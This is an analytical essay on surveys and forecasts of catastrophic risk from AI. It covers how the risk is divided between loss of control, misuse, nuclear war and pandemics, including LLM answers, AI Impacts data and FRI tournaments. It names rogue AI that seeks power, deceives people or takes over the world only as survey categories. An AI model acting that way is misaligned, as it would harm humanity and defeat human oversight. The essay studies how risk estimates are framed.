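- An optimist puts the total at 2% and gives takeover a share of 20%, which makes 0.4%.

Their probabilities of takeover average 20.2%, but multiplying their average total probability of catastrophe (26%) by the average share they assign to takeover (50%) gives only 13%.

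The average share also misrepresents what the two people's estimates together imply once a catastrophe has happened. If each person is equally likely to be right, the share for takeover is 20.2% / 26%, or about 78%, because the catastrophe is evidence that the pessimist was right. Averaging everyone's shares equally gives someone who thinks catastrophe almost impossible as much weight as someone who expects it. To avoid this, the survey's organisers would have to multiply each person's share by that person's total probability of catastrophe before averaging.

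### The answers of 241 language models

In November 2026, the psychologist Kauk asked 241 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, from 33 developers for both the overall probability of an AI catastrophe and its cause (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The first question, which Kauk took from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

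The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The middle 90% of answers from researchers who answered the same question ranged from 0% to 70%.

Each model also had to choose the most likely primary cause, supposing that the outcome had occurred. Kauk offered four categories in random order.

| Cause | Examples in the prompt | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
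| Rogue AI | AI systems that seek power, deceive people or pursue flawed goals | 88% |
| AI race | Competition that leads companies and armies to deploy unsafe AI or cede control to it | 10% |
| Organisational risks | Accidents, leaks and theft at AI developers | 1% |
| Malicious use | Bioterrorism, propaganda and surveillance | 0% |

The 88% is the share of the models' responses in which rogue AI was the leading cause, not its share of the risk, so multiplying it by 10% does not give an 8.8% risk from rogue AI. If every model gave rogue AI 40% and each of the other causes 20%, rogue AI would be the leading cause in every response, but its conditional share would be only 40%.

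The answers do set some limits on the share. The leading cause out of four must have at least 25%. If 88% of answers give rogue AI 25% and the rest give it nothing, its average share is 22%. At the other extreme, 88% of answers give it 100%, and the rest give it just under 50%, since another cause leads there. The average is then about 94%:

0.88 × 100% + 0.12 × 50% = 94%

If the total probability of catastrophe is 10%, the probability of one caused by rogue AI could be anywhere from 2.2% to 9.4%. The 0% for malicious use is also easy to misread as no risk, because a model that gave malicious use a 30% share and rogue AI 40% would still never name malicious use.

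The two sets of results may therefore be closer than they look. Suppose someone's answers matched the average shares in the survey by Clarke and colleagues, with about half for the three takeover scenarios and at least 15% for misuse. If they counted all three takeover scenarios as rogue AI, they would choose rogue AI. A survey of a thousand such people would show 100% for rogue AI and 0% for malicious use, even though they all considered misuse a serious danger.

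The categories also overlap, since competition may lead a company to deploy an AI system that then goes rogue. Kauk acknowledged in the prompt that causes can interact and told the models to choose the most important driver. The prompt had no "other" option for causes outside the four categories.

The agreement among the models is weak evidence about the actual risk, because they learned from much of the same text. They mentioned surveys, polls, experts or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Kauk notes that the training data may have included the question and published answers to it. The narrow range around 10% plausibly reflects both an average of what people have written and how developers have trained the models to respond.

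A standard formula shows how much such common influences matter. If the errors of any two of n estimates have a correlation of r, the average of all n is only as informative as this number of independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The correlation between the models' errors is unknown, but if it were 0.5, the 241 models would provide about as much information as two independent judges. Adding a thousand more models would hardly change that. The answers about causes have the same weakness, since much of the public writing on AI risk that the models could have learned from is about loss of control.

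Some of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as simple repetition. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher totals. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Models that reasoned for longer gave nearly the same best guess, but the upper end of their range was a few percentage points higher.

Kauk considers it possible that capable models are beginning to draw on some knowledge of their own abilities, though the results don't show this. Newer models also agree with one another more closely, which would fit that idea, but they may just have more training data in common. Researchers could test this by training models on data without any published estimates of AI risk and seeing whether they still answer 10%.

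## Surveys that ask about the whole and a part separately

A survey can also ask separately for the total probability of an AI catastrophe and the probability of one route to it. Suppose a respondent gives 20% to an AI catastrophe of any kind and 12% to one that results from loss of control. Subtracting leaves 8% for the other routes, and dividing 12% by 20% gives loss of control a conditional share of 60%. Respondents don't have to imagine that a catastrophe has already happened or divide 100% among a list of scenarios.

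The calculation works only if the part is no larger than the whole, but in the best-known surveys of AI researchers, the answers for the part were larger.

### Loss of control above the total

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people (15%) took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, which also appeared in a journal in 2025.

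AI Impacts asked respondents for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and worded the cause differently in different versions of the question. In the general version, the cause was "future AI advances", and in the control version it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third version, added in 2023, was the same as the general one but limited to outcomes within 100 years.

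| Version | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Inability to control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| General, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

If humanity dies out because people cannot control advanced AI, advances in AI have presumably helped cause it. Every catastrophe that counts for the control version should therefore count for the general version, which also covers catastrophes that AI causes through war, misuse or any other route. Yet the median answer to the control version was twice the median answer to the general version in both years. Taken literally, the 2023 means attribute 120% of the total risk to loss of control (19.4 / 16.2), leaving −3.2 percentage points for all other routes.

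AI Impacts treats the control version as the narrower of the two, but some respondents might not. They could hold that when people fail to control a technology, their failure, rather than the technology, causes the disaster.

The 100-year version also covers only part of the total risk, so its mean should be lower than the general one, and it is. The two means imply that about 89% of the risk falls within the next century, but the 1.8-point difference between them is small enough to be due to chance.

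### Who answered which version

No researcher directly contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. The discrepancy could be explained if the people who answered the control version were more pessimistic, but AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, which makes this less likely. Differences between groups can be very large when people select themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reported that people who chose to attend an event at Harvard University gave an average of 50.5% beforehand on a slightly altered form of the general question, three times the researchers' average.

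In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods, lead researcher Katja Grace writes that about 95% of all respondents answered one of the three versions of the extinction question. She was responding to people who had misread the smaller groups as a sign that most respondents skipped it. So few did that their absence is unlikely to have made one group much more pessimistic than another.

Random groups still differ by luck, and the spread of the answers shows by how much. The standard deviation was 23 points for the general version and 26 for the control version. From these one can calculate the standard error of the difference between the means, which is roughly the gap that luck alone would typically produce:

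√(23² / 1,321 + 26² / 661) ≈ 1.2 points

The gap of 3.2 points is about 2.7 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in fewer than one survey in a hundred. The 2022 gap of 4.8 points comes from much smaller groups and is only about 1.8 times its standard error, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it is in the same direction.

If every researcher would have given the part no higher an estimate than the whole, a random group asked about the part would rarely give estimates this much higher than a random group asked about the whole. So some researchers would probably have given the narrower question a higher number, at least as they understood it. They might well have noticed the problem if they had seen both questions together.

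### Why the median doubled

People often estimate probabilities in round numbers such as 5%, 10% or 20%. The median of such answers tends to jump from one round number to the next, so a modest difference between two groups can look like a doubling.

Grace and colleagues report that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the version. The 51.4% must belong to the control version, because its median was 10%, which means at least half of its respondents gave 10% or more. That majority was so small that if ten of the 661 respondents had written 5% instead of 10%, the median would have fallen below 10%.

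Round numbers can't explain the gap between the means, because a mean doesn't depend on which answer falls in the middle. The middle half of the answers also covered a wider range for the control version (29 percentage points) than for the general one (19 points). Those ranges would fit quartiles of 1% and 30% for the control version and 1% and 20% for the general one. If those are the quartiles, the control wording hardly affected people who thought the risk negligible and mainly raised the answers of people who were already fairly worried.

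### Supposing that people cannot control AI

Some respondents may have answered a different question from the one AI Impacts intended. The phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" can sound like something that will happen, so a reader may take it as given and estimate only how likely it is to end in extinction or disempowerment. That conditional probability can easily be higher than the total.

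Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone in a group believes the following:

- There is a 30% chance that people will be unable to control advanced AI.
- If they are unable to, there is a 40% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment.
- AI has a further 4% chance of causing such a catastrophe in some other way.

The probability of a catastrophe through loss of control is 12% (0.3 × 0.4), and the total is 16%. Anyone who takes the inability as given will answer 40% to the control version. If a quarter of the group does this, the average answer is:

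0.75 × 12% + 0.25 × 40% = 19%

These beliefs are perfectly coherent, and they produce nearly the same means as the actual survey.

AI Impacts tries to catch misunderstandings of this kind before it sends out a survey by having test respondents say aloud what they think the questions mean and how they would answer. This makes a widespread misreading less likely, but a misreading by a minority of respondents would be enough to cause the gap.

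On this reading, if every researcher had taken it as given that people cannot control AI, the 19.4% would be the average estimate of the chance that uncontrolled AI leads to extinction or severe disempowerment. The probability of a catastrophe through loss of control would then be lower than 19.4%. If there were a 50% chance that people cannot control AI, for example, that probability would be 9.7%, which is below the general mean of 16.2%.

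### A cause that is spelled out

A different explanation comes from support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994. They argued that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. In their theory, a person compares the support for a hypothesis A, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it, with the support for the alternative B:

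judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Describing the same event in more detail can lead people to judge it more likely, because the details remind them of possibilities they had overlooked or make those possibilities easier to imagine. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. For example, people who separately estimate the share of deaths due to heart disease, cancer and other natural causes tend to give figures that add up to more than other people's single estimate for "natural causes".

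Researchers asked about extinction from "future AI advances" have to think of a way it could happen, while those asked about an inability to control AI are given one. Suppose the general wording brings to mind 4 units of support for a catastrophe and 21 against it. The judged probability is then 4 / 25, or 16%. If the control wording adds one more unit for catastrophe, the judged probability rises to 5 / 26, or about 19%.

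In the usual unpacking effect, the probabilities people give to several parts add up to more than the probability given to the whole. A single part exceeding the whole is more extreme, because the people judging the whole must give that part very little thought. But Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an example in 1983, when people gave a higher probability to an earthquake in California causing a deadly flood than others gave to a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

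The control wording may also make people think of permanent disempowerment, which seems a small further step once people have lost control of AI systems and, with it, some of their power. Readers of the general version may think first of extinction, which is harder to imagine. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how respondents divided their probability between the two outcomes, and suggests that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind.

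### Could the data decide between these explanations?

The published results make chance an unlikely explanation for the gap, and they show that round numbers exaggerate it but don't create it. They don't distinguish between the conditional reading and the unpacking effect, because both would raise answers to the control version. The 100-year version doesn't help either, because it narrows the event with a deadline, which neither names a cause nor gives readers anything they might mistakenly take as given.

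AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers and summarised them in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Researchers could use the answers to check whether the gap is smaller among respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of very capable AI. If detailed wording mainly supplies ideas that people lack, it should influence these respondents less. However, they may also be less likely to misread the question, so a smaller gap would fit both explanations.

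A new experiment could better test whether people read the control version as a conditional question. One group would answer that version unchanged. A second would estimate the chance that people will be unable to control advanced AI, and then the chance of a catastrophe if so. Multiplying each person's two answers would give their probability of a catastrophe by this route, with no ambiguity about the condition. If the average product fell well below 16%, the conditional reading would be the better explanation, although splitting a question into steps can itself change the answers. A third group could see the general and control versions side by side, which would show how many people still give the part a higher probability than the whole when the comparison is obvious.

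### Other answers that don't fit together

All respondents also received another question about very bad outcomes. It asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people) will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Respondents gave the extremely bad option a median of 5% and a mean of 9%.

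The mean across all three versions of the extinction question was about 16.6%. Nearly everyone answered both that question and the five-option one, so the difference can't come from comparing different people. The 9% should, if anything, have been the higher figure, because respondents were assuming very capable machines and could count bad outcomes other than extinction. There are exceptions, such as a catastrophe that weaker AI causes before machines reach this level, but they would explain the difference only if respondents thought them quite likely.

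The number of options could explain it more easily, because an equal division gives 50% to a catastrophe in a yes-or-no question but 20% to each of five options. In the model above for the survey by Clarke and colleagues, an average belief of about 5% and a weight of 0.25 on the equal division would produce both means. The weight must vary between people, because 42% of respondents gave the extremely bad option less than 5%, the lowest answer possible with a weight of 0.25.

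This doesn't explain why the control version had a higher mean than the general one. Both ask whether a single event will happen, so dividing the probability equally between yes and no gives 50% for both versions.

The survey's forecasts of when AI will match human workers contain a contradiction like the one about loss of control. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, so the date for occupations should be no later.

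Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the gap exists. They note that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The respondents who forecast occupations had also just considered several specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. The extra detail may have made the event seem further away by drawing attention to the obstacles.

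The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, also saw inconsistencies in the 2023 answers. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that, two years after machines became better than humans at every task, AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions. Thezvi thought the chance should be close to 100% as soon as machines became better at every task. The answers aren't strictly contradictory, because "better" and "vastly better" are different, but they suggest that many respondents did not work out what one answer implied for the next.

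### What AI Impacts concludes

AI Impacts says it uses several wordings partly because experts' predictions are often inconsistent when the wording changes. It claims only that the median researcher puts the risk of extinction or something similar at 5% or more. It explains in a footnote that some people give at least 5% to the risk over all time, others to the risk in the next 100 years, and others to a more specific version of the problem, so the whole group can be said to put the total at 5% or more.

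The argument is valid if the respondents are coherent, but the same reasoning leads to a higher number. Half of the people who saw the control version gave at least 10% to what AI Impacts considers only part of the risk, so they should give at least 10% to the total. Because AI Impacts chose them at random, half of everyone else should too. But the people who estimated the total gave a median of 5%.

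The 5% is a reasonable minimum for the median because every version gave a median at least that high. It also doesn't depend on people with a special interest in the subject, since the median was 5% even among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. But we can't tell from the results how much of the total belongs to loss of control.

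### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts collected its next set of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio summarised the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

The median for the general version had risen to 10%, while the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%, another case of a median jumping between round numbers. The control version, which covers only part of that risk, had a median of 10% in 2022 and 2023, so its median would still be the higher one only if it had also risen above 10%.

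The means suggest that the underlying problem remains. Portfolio gives an average of 18.2% across all three versions, from 1,489 answers. If AI Impacts again gave half of the respondents the general version and a quarter each of the others, the control and 100-year versions must have averaged about 18.1% together. The 100-year mean should be no higher than the general version's 18.3%, which covers all time, so the control version must have averaged at least about 18%. Loss of control would then account for nearly all of the total, leaving almost nothing for war, misuse and other routes.

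The gap may also have persisted in full view. If the 100-year version was again 1.8 points below the general one, the control version averaged about 19.7%, 1.4 points above the total. But the averages fit equally well with a control average just below the total.

A separate set of questions makes it hard to believe that researchers see loss of control as nearly the only danger. Researchers rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. According to Portfolio, around 70% thought dangerous groups gaining access to powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. These ratings can't provide the missing breakdown, because a scenario may cause concern by being likely or by being disastrous, as Grace and colleagues point out about the 2023 version. An engineered virus can also be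 a serious worry without threatening humanity's existence.

### An earlier survey with two causes

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed people who work on long-term AI risk and published their answers in *Existential risk from AI survey results*. He asked two questions about the future being much less valuable than it could have been. In one, the cause was that humanity does too little technical research on AI safety. In the other, it was that AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended.

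Many catastrophes would count under both of these estimates, so the two can't be added to get a total. If a company deploys an AI system that seizes power because nobody has worked out how to prevent it, too little research and unintended behaviour are both to blame. Other catastrophes would have only one of these causes. The company might have ignored a solution that researchers had already found, in which case more research would not have helped. Or a terrorist might carry out an attack using an AI system that does exactly what the terrorist wants, when better research on safeguards would have prevented the attack.

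Suppose a respondent answers 15% to the question about research and 25% to the question about unintended behaviour. The probability that at least one of these causes ruins the future is between 25% and 40%, depending on how much they overlap. Neither limit is the total risk from AI, because both questions can miss some scenarios. For example, a dictator might use obedient AI to hold power forever, and more technical safety research might not have prevented it.

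Respondents could also give a higher answer for too little research than for unintended behaviour without contradicting themselves, since neither event contains the other. This makes Bensinger's questions easier to answer coherently than those of AI Impacts, but it also leaves the difference between the two answers without a clear meaning.

A commenter pointed out that Bensinger's respondents gave notably higher estimates than those in three earlier anonymous surveys with somewhat similar questions. The commenter suggested that some researchers might think the future depends heavily on small differences in how people set things up. Those researchers would give high probabilities because people are unlikely to arrange everything perfectly. Bensinger's respondents might then count a future as a failure if everyone lives well but humanity achieves only a small fraction of what it could have.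 Few of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys would call that future extinction or severe disempowerment.

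## Forecasts that divide catastrophe between AI and other causes

The AI Impacts surveys compared the risk from one route with the total risk from AI. Other forecasts compare the total risk from AI with the risk from everything else, including nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasters estimate the probability of a catastrophe from any cause, then the probability of one from each cause. Dividing the probability for AI by the probability for any cause gives AI's share of the risk.

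AI's share of the total risk shows whether a forecaster is worried about AI in particular or about the world in general. A forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% from AI and 6% from all causes attributes five sixths of the risk to AI. Another who also puts the risk from AI at 5%, but the risk from all causes at 50%, attributes a tenth of it to AI.

Forecasters who divide the risk of catastrophe between AI and other causes need a rule for events with several causes, such as a nuclear war started by an AI system or a pandemic started by terrorists with an AI-designed virus.

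### Toby Ord's table

Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* contains an early example, a table of his personal estimates of how likely each of several causes is to bring about an existential catastrophe within 100 years. He counts extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as existential catastrophes.

| Cause | Ord's estimate | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
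| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Natural disasters such as asteroid impacts | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| All causes | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

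Ord's estimates for the individual causes add up to about 19%, more than his total of one in six. If the causes were independent, the total would be 17.8%. That rounds to one in six, while 19% rounds to one in five, so his total fits independent causes slightly better than mutually exclusive ones.

The gap is very weak evidence about how Ord thinks the causes interact. He warns that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Cutting his figure for engineered pandemics to a third would lower the sum by 2.2 percentage points, nearly the whole gap.

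AI accounts for 60% of Ord's total (10% / 16.7%), but it is unclear what he includes under "unaligned AI". The blogger MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, lists five possibilities:

- AI systems that do not even try to do what their operators want;
- systems that try but make catastrophic mistakes;
- systems that successfully obey a malicious or power-hungry operator;
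- systems that follow the values people believe they have, which turn out to be the wrong ones;
- systems that cause harm as a by-product, for instance by destabilising nuclear strategy.

Ord focuses on AI systems that seize control of the future. He also mentions a slow slide into an AI-controlled world and the deliberate misuse of powerful AI, but calls these "other threats". MichaelA couldn't tell whether Ord's 10% estimate covers all five scenarios or leaves some out because Ord considers them negligible or didn't estimate them.

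Some AI catastrophes may therefore be counted in other rows. Ord's 2% for "other human-made risks" includes dystopian scenarios, which could cover a dictator who uses AI surveillance to stay in power forever. If part of that 2% belongs to AI, AI's share of the total is higher than 60%.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute collected similar estimates in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a post that Bridget Williams co-wrote with the institute. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and existential risk in general. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most of the institute's superforecasters qualified by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament.

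Participants discussed their forecasts in teams, tried to persuade one another and revised their answers. In 2022 the institute could not yet judge the accuracy of forecasts for distant dates such as 2100, so for those dates it rewarded the participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts.

The tournament used two definitions:

- In a catastrophe, more than 10% of humans die within five years.
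- In an extinction, fewer than 5,000 humans remain.

Neither includes a future in which AI systems rule permanently over a large human population, which Ord would count.

For the extinction question, forecasters estimated the probability that AI "will cause" such an event. That wording alone does not settle how to classify a nuclear war started by an AI system. A forecaster could count it under nuclear weapons because they kill the people, under AI because it set events in motion, or under both.

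Rose Hadshar and the institute report the superforecasters' median answers for 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the medians | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Any cause, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Readers given only one of these comparisons would get the wrong idea of the other.

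Ord and the superforecasters roughly agree about the ratio of nuclear to natural risk, but Ord considers AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, compared with about five times for the superforecasters. Part of this difference may come from Ord's broader definition, since AI could permanently disempower people without killing them. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters disagree about the size of AI, nuclear and natural risks but agree about the ratios between them, which is not true of AI.

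### What the gap can mean

The estimates for the individual causes add up to 1.07 percentage points less than the total for catastrophe, and 0.53 points less for extinction. For a single coherent forecaster, the total would equal the sum minus any overlap between causes, plus a residual for causes not on the list, such as climate change or an unforeseen technology. If one person had given all the answers about catastrophe, the residual would have to exceed the overlap by 1.07 points. The residual could be 1.07% with no overlap, or 3.07% with an overlap of 2 points, so the gap doesn't show that the forecasters avoided double counting.

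The gap may also be partly an artefact, because medians for separate questions need not add up. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which limits how much of the gap the use of medians can explain. If forecasters fell in the same order on every question, from least to most worried, the same person's answers would supply all the medians, and any gap would reflect what that person believed.

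The order was not very consistent. The pathogen figures came from a separate post-tournament survey that not everyone answered. The institute left pathogens out of the main tournament because some of its funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

The gap between the separately stated total and the sum of the listed causes matters much more for extinction than for catastrophe. AI accounts for 24% of the stated total for catastrophe and 27% of the sum, but for extinction it accounts for 38% of the stated total and 81% of the sum. More than half of the superforecasters' stated total for extinction belongs to no listed cause, so a reader who sees only the list might wrongly conclude that they attribute nearly all extinction risk to AI.

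Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend on the format in which people give them. In a parallel survey of the public, respondents gave risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in a million, than when they used percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format had less influence on the tournament's participants, because the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even a far smaller effect could change AI's share of extinction risk if it lowered some estimates more than others.

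### Experts and superforecasters

The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, and most of all about AI.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The experts' AI figures come from about 30 AI specialists, while their totals are medians for experts from a wider range of fields. Dividing the AI figures by the totals gives AI 60% of the catastrophe risk and 50% of the extinction risk, but these shares mix different people's beliefs. Subtracting the AI figures has the same weakness, but it leaves similar estimates of catastrophe risk from other causes, about 8% for the experts and 7% for the superforecasters. This suggests that the two groups disagree mostly about AI. The institute reports that their views were closest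 on nuclear war.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because their forecasts of distant events would not soon be proved wrong. People most worried about AI also overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

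The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about existential risk is common. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, and suspected that the experts who joined and stayed were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. If so, another group of experts might assign AI a smaller share of the risk.

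Participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median for extinction by AI was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. Their median for an AI catastrophe was 1.82%, slightly below the 2.13% for the whole group. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting one another, which may only mean that they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

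### A question that left out the cause

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that, under that assumption, the superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by AI from 0.225% to 1%. AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

The first question was about extinction caused by AI, but the second was about "the probability of human extinction", with no cause named. If the second question is taken literally, its answers should be compared with the totals for all causes. Those totals were also 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, so on that reading the assumption about AGI would not have changed the forecasts.

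Many respondents probably thought the second question was about AI, because it mentioned AGI. The superforecasters' true increase could be anywhere from nothing to fourfold, depending on how many of them read the question that way.

### Asking for the share directly

In *Ragnarök Question Series*, on the forecasting website Metaculus, Tamay asked whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to "an artificial intelligence failure-mode". The median probability among 368 forecasters was 35%, and the mean was 40.2%.

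Metaculus also forecast a 3.99% chance of an AI failure that reduces the population by more than 10% before 2100. If that figure and the 35% AI share referred to the same kind of event and came from the same people, the probability of a catastrophe from any cause would be about 11% (3.99% / 35%). That is close to the superforecasters' 9%, although AI made up only about 24% of their total.

Failure of AI is also a narrower category than catastrophe caused by AI. If a terrorist uses an AI system to design a virus and the system does exactly what it is told, the AI has not obviously failed.

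### Wave 9 of the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. In Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked about catastrophes from AI and from any cause. The threshold was again the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. (The same wave had a question about much smaller harm events.)

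The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers from a panel whose members answered under different assumptions about AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AI's share of all catastrophic risk |
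|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | About 30% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 67% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute calculated AI's share by dividing each person's AI figure by the same person's total and then taking the median of those ratios, which avoids mixing different people's beliefs. The result for rapid progress happens to equal the ratio of the two medians (10% / 15%), but the two methods can give different results.

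If the same were true for slow progress, a 2% risk from AI and a 30% share would imply a total risk of about 6.7%. Subtracting the risk from AI leaves about 5 percentage points for other causes in both scenarios. The typical expert may therefore expect rapid progress to add a large risk from AI but barely change the risk from other causes.

That would be a little surprising, since powerful AI might make wars worse or help stop pandemics. The two effects could cancel out. Or the experts may have counted every disaster that AI makes worse as an AI catastrophe, so their estimates for other causes would hardly change.

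Each share assumes a particular scenario, so neither is the experts' overall view. Suppose someone thinks slow and rapid progress are equally likely and ignores everything in between. Using the figures above, the risk from AI is then 6% and the total risk is about 10.8%, so AI's share is about 55%. This is above the midpoint of the two shares, 30% and 67%, because the total risk is higher in the rapid scenario.

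The panel's experts appear less worried than the AI specialists in the 2022 tournament, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% without assuming rapid progress. But the institute recruited the two groups differently, so the gap is poor evidence that experts have become less worried over time.

### Is AI part of every catastrophe?

In their written reasons, the experts disagreed about whether AI can be separated from other causes of catastrophe. Those who gave AI a large share of the risk argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine, while those who gave it a smaller share thought the main other causes would remain substantial dangers by themselves.

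Forecasters could agree about which disasters are likely and still attribute different shares of the risk to AI. The institute's summary describes the AI question as covering a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" in one place and an "AI-related" catastrophe in others. A nuclear war in which both sides used AI to analyse intelligence would be related to AI in some sense, but AI might not have directly caused it.

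An AI-assisted pandemic shows how much the label can matter. Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe from any cause 15%, made up of:

- 7% for disasters that AI causes without a pathogen;
- 3% for pandemics that people start with the help of AI;
- 2% for other pandemics;
- 3% for nuclear war and everything else.

| Where the AI-assisted pandemic goes | AI | Pandemics | Everything else | Sum | AI's share of the 15% |
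|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under AI | 10% | 2% | 3% | 15% | 67% |
| Under pandemics | 7% | 5% | 3% | 15% | 47% |
| Under both | 10% | 5% | 3% | 18% | 67% |

The forecaster's beliefs and the true total of 15% are the same in every row, but the portion of the risk attributed to AI is two thirds under one rule and less than half under another. The third rule gives AI the same share as the first but counts 3 percentage points twice.

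How much AI's share could change in the actual forecasts depends on which cause overlaps with AI. If none of the superforecasters' 0.8% for engineered pathogens was already in their AI figure, counting all of it as AI risk would raise AI's share of catastrophe from 24% to 32%. Doing the same with their 4% for nuclear weapons would raise it to 68%. In Ord's table, by contrast, counting engineered pandemics as AI risk would raise AI's share of the total from 60% to 80%, while counting nuclear war would add less than one percentage point.

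These are upper limits, since AI would surely not be involved in every engineered pandemic or nuclear war. But the nuclear example suggests that whether AI or nuclear weapons come first in the superforecasters' list could depend on the rule for mixed cases.

A rule that attributes an event to AI whenever it would not have happened without AI is clear, but it could become uninformative. Once armies, laboratories and power grids all depend on AI, nearly any disaster might qualify. A rule based only on what physically kills people could attribute too little to AI, because it would count an AI system taking over the world with a virus as a pandemic.

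Comparing the total risk under slow and rapid progress avoids having to assign each catastrophe to a category. The median total is 15% with rapid progress, and the rough figure inferred above for slow progress is 6.7%. The difference of about 8 percentage points includes any extra risk from AI-assisted pandemics and wars. It doesn't include all the risk from AI, because the world with slow progress has AI too. Worlds with rapid progress may also differ in other ways, such as fiercer competition between states.

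### Sceptics and the concerned

The definition of catastrophe can matter as much as the choice of cause. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptical of it. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and trying to understand why they disagreed.

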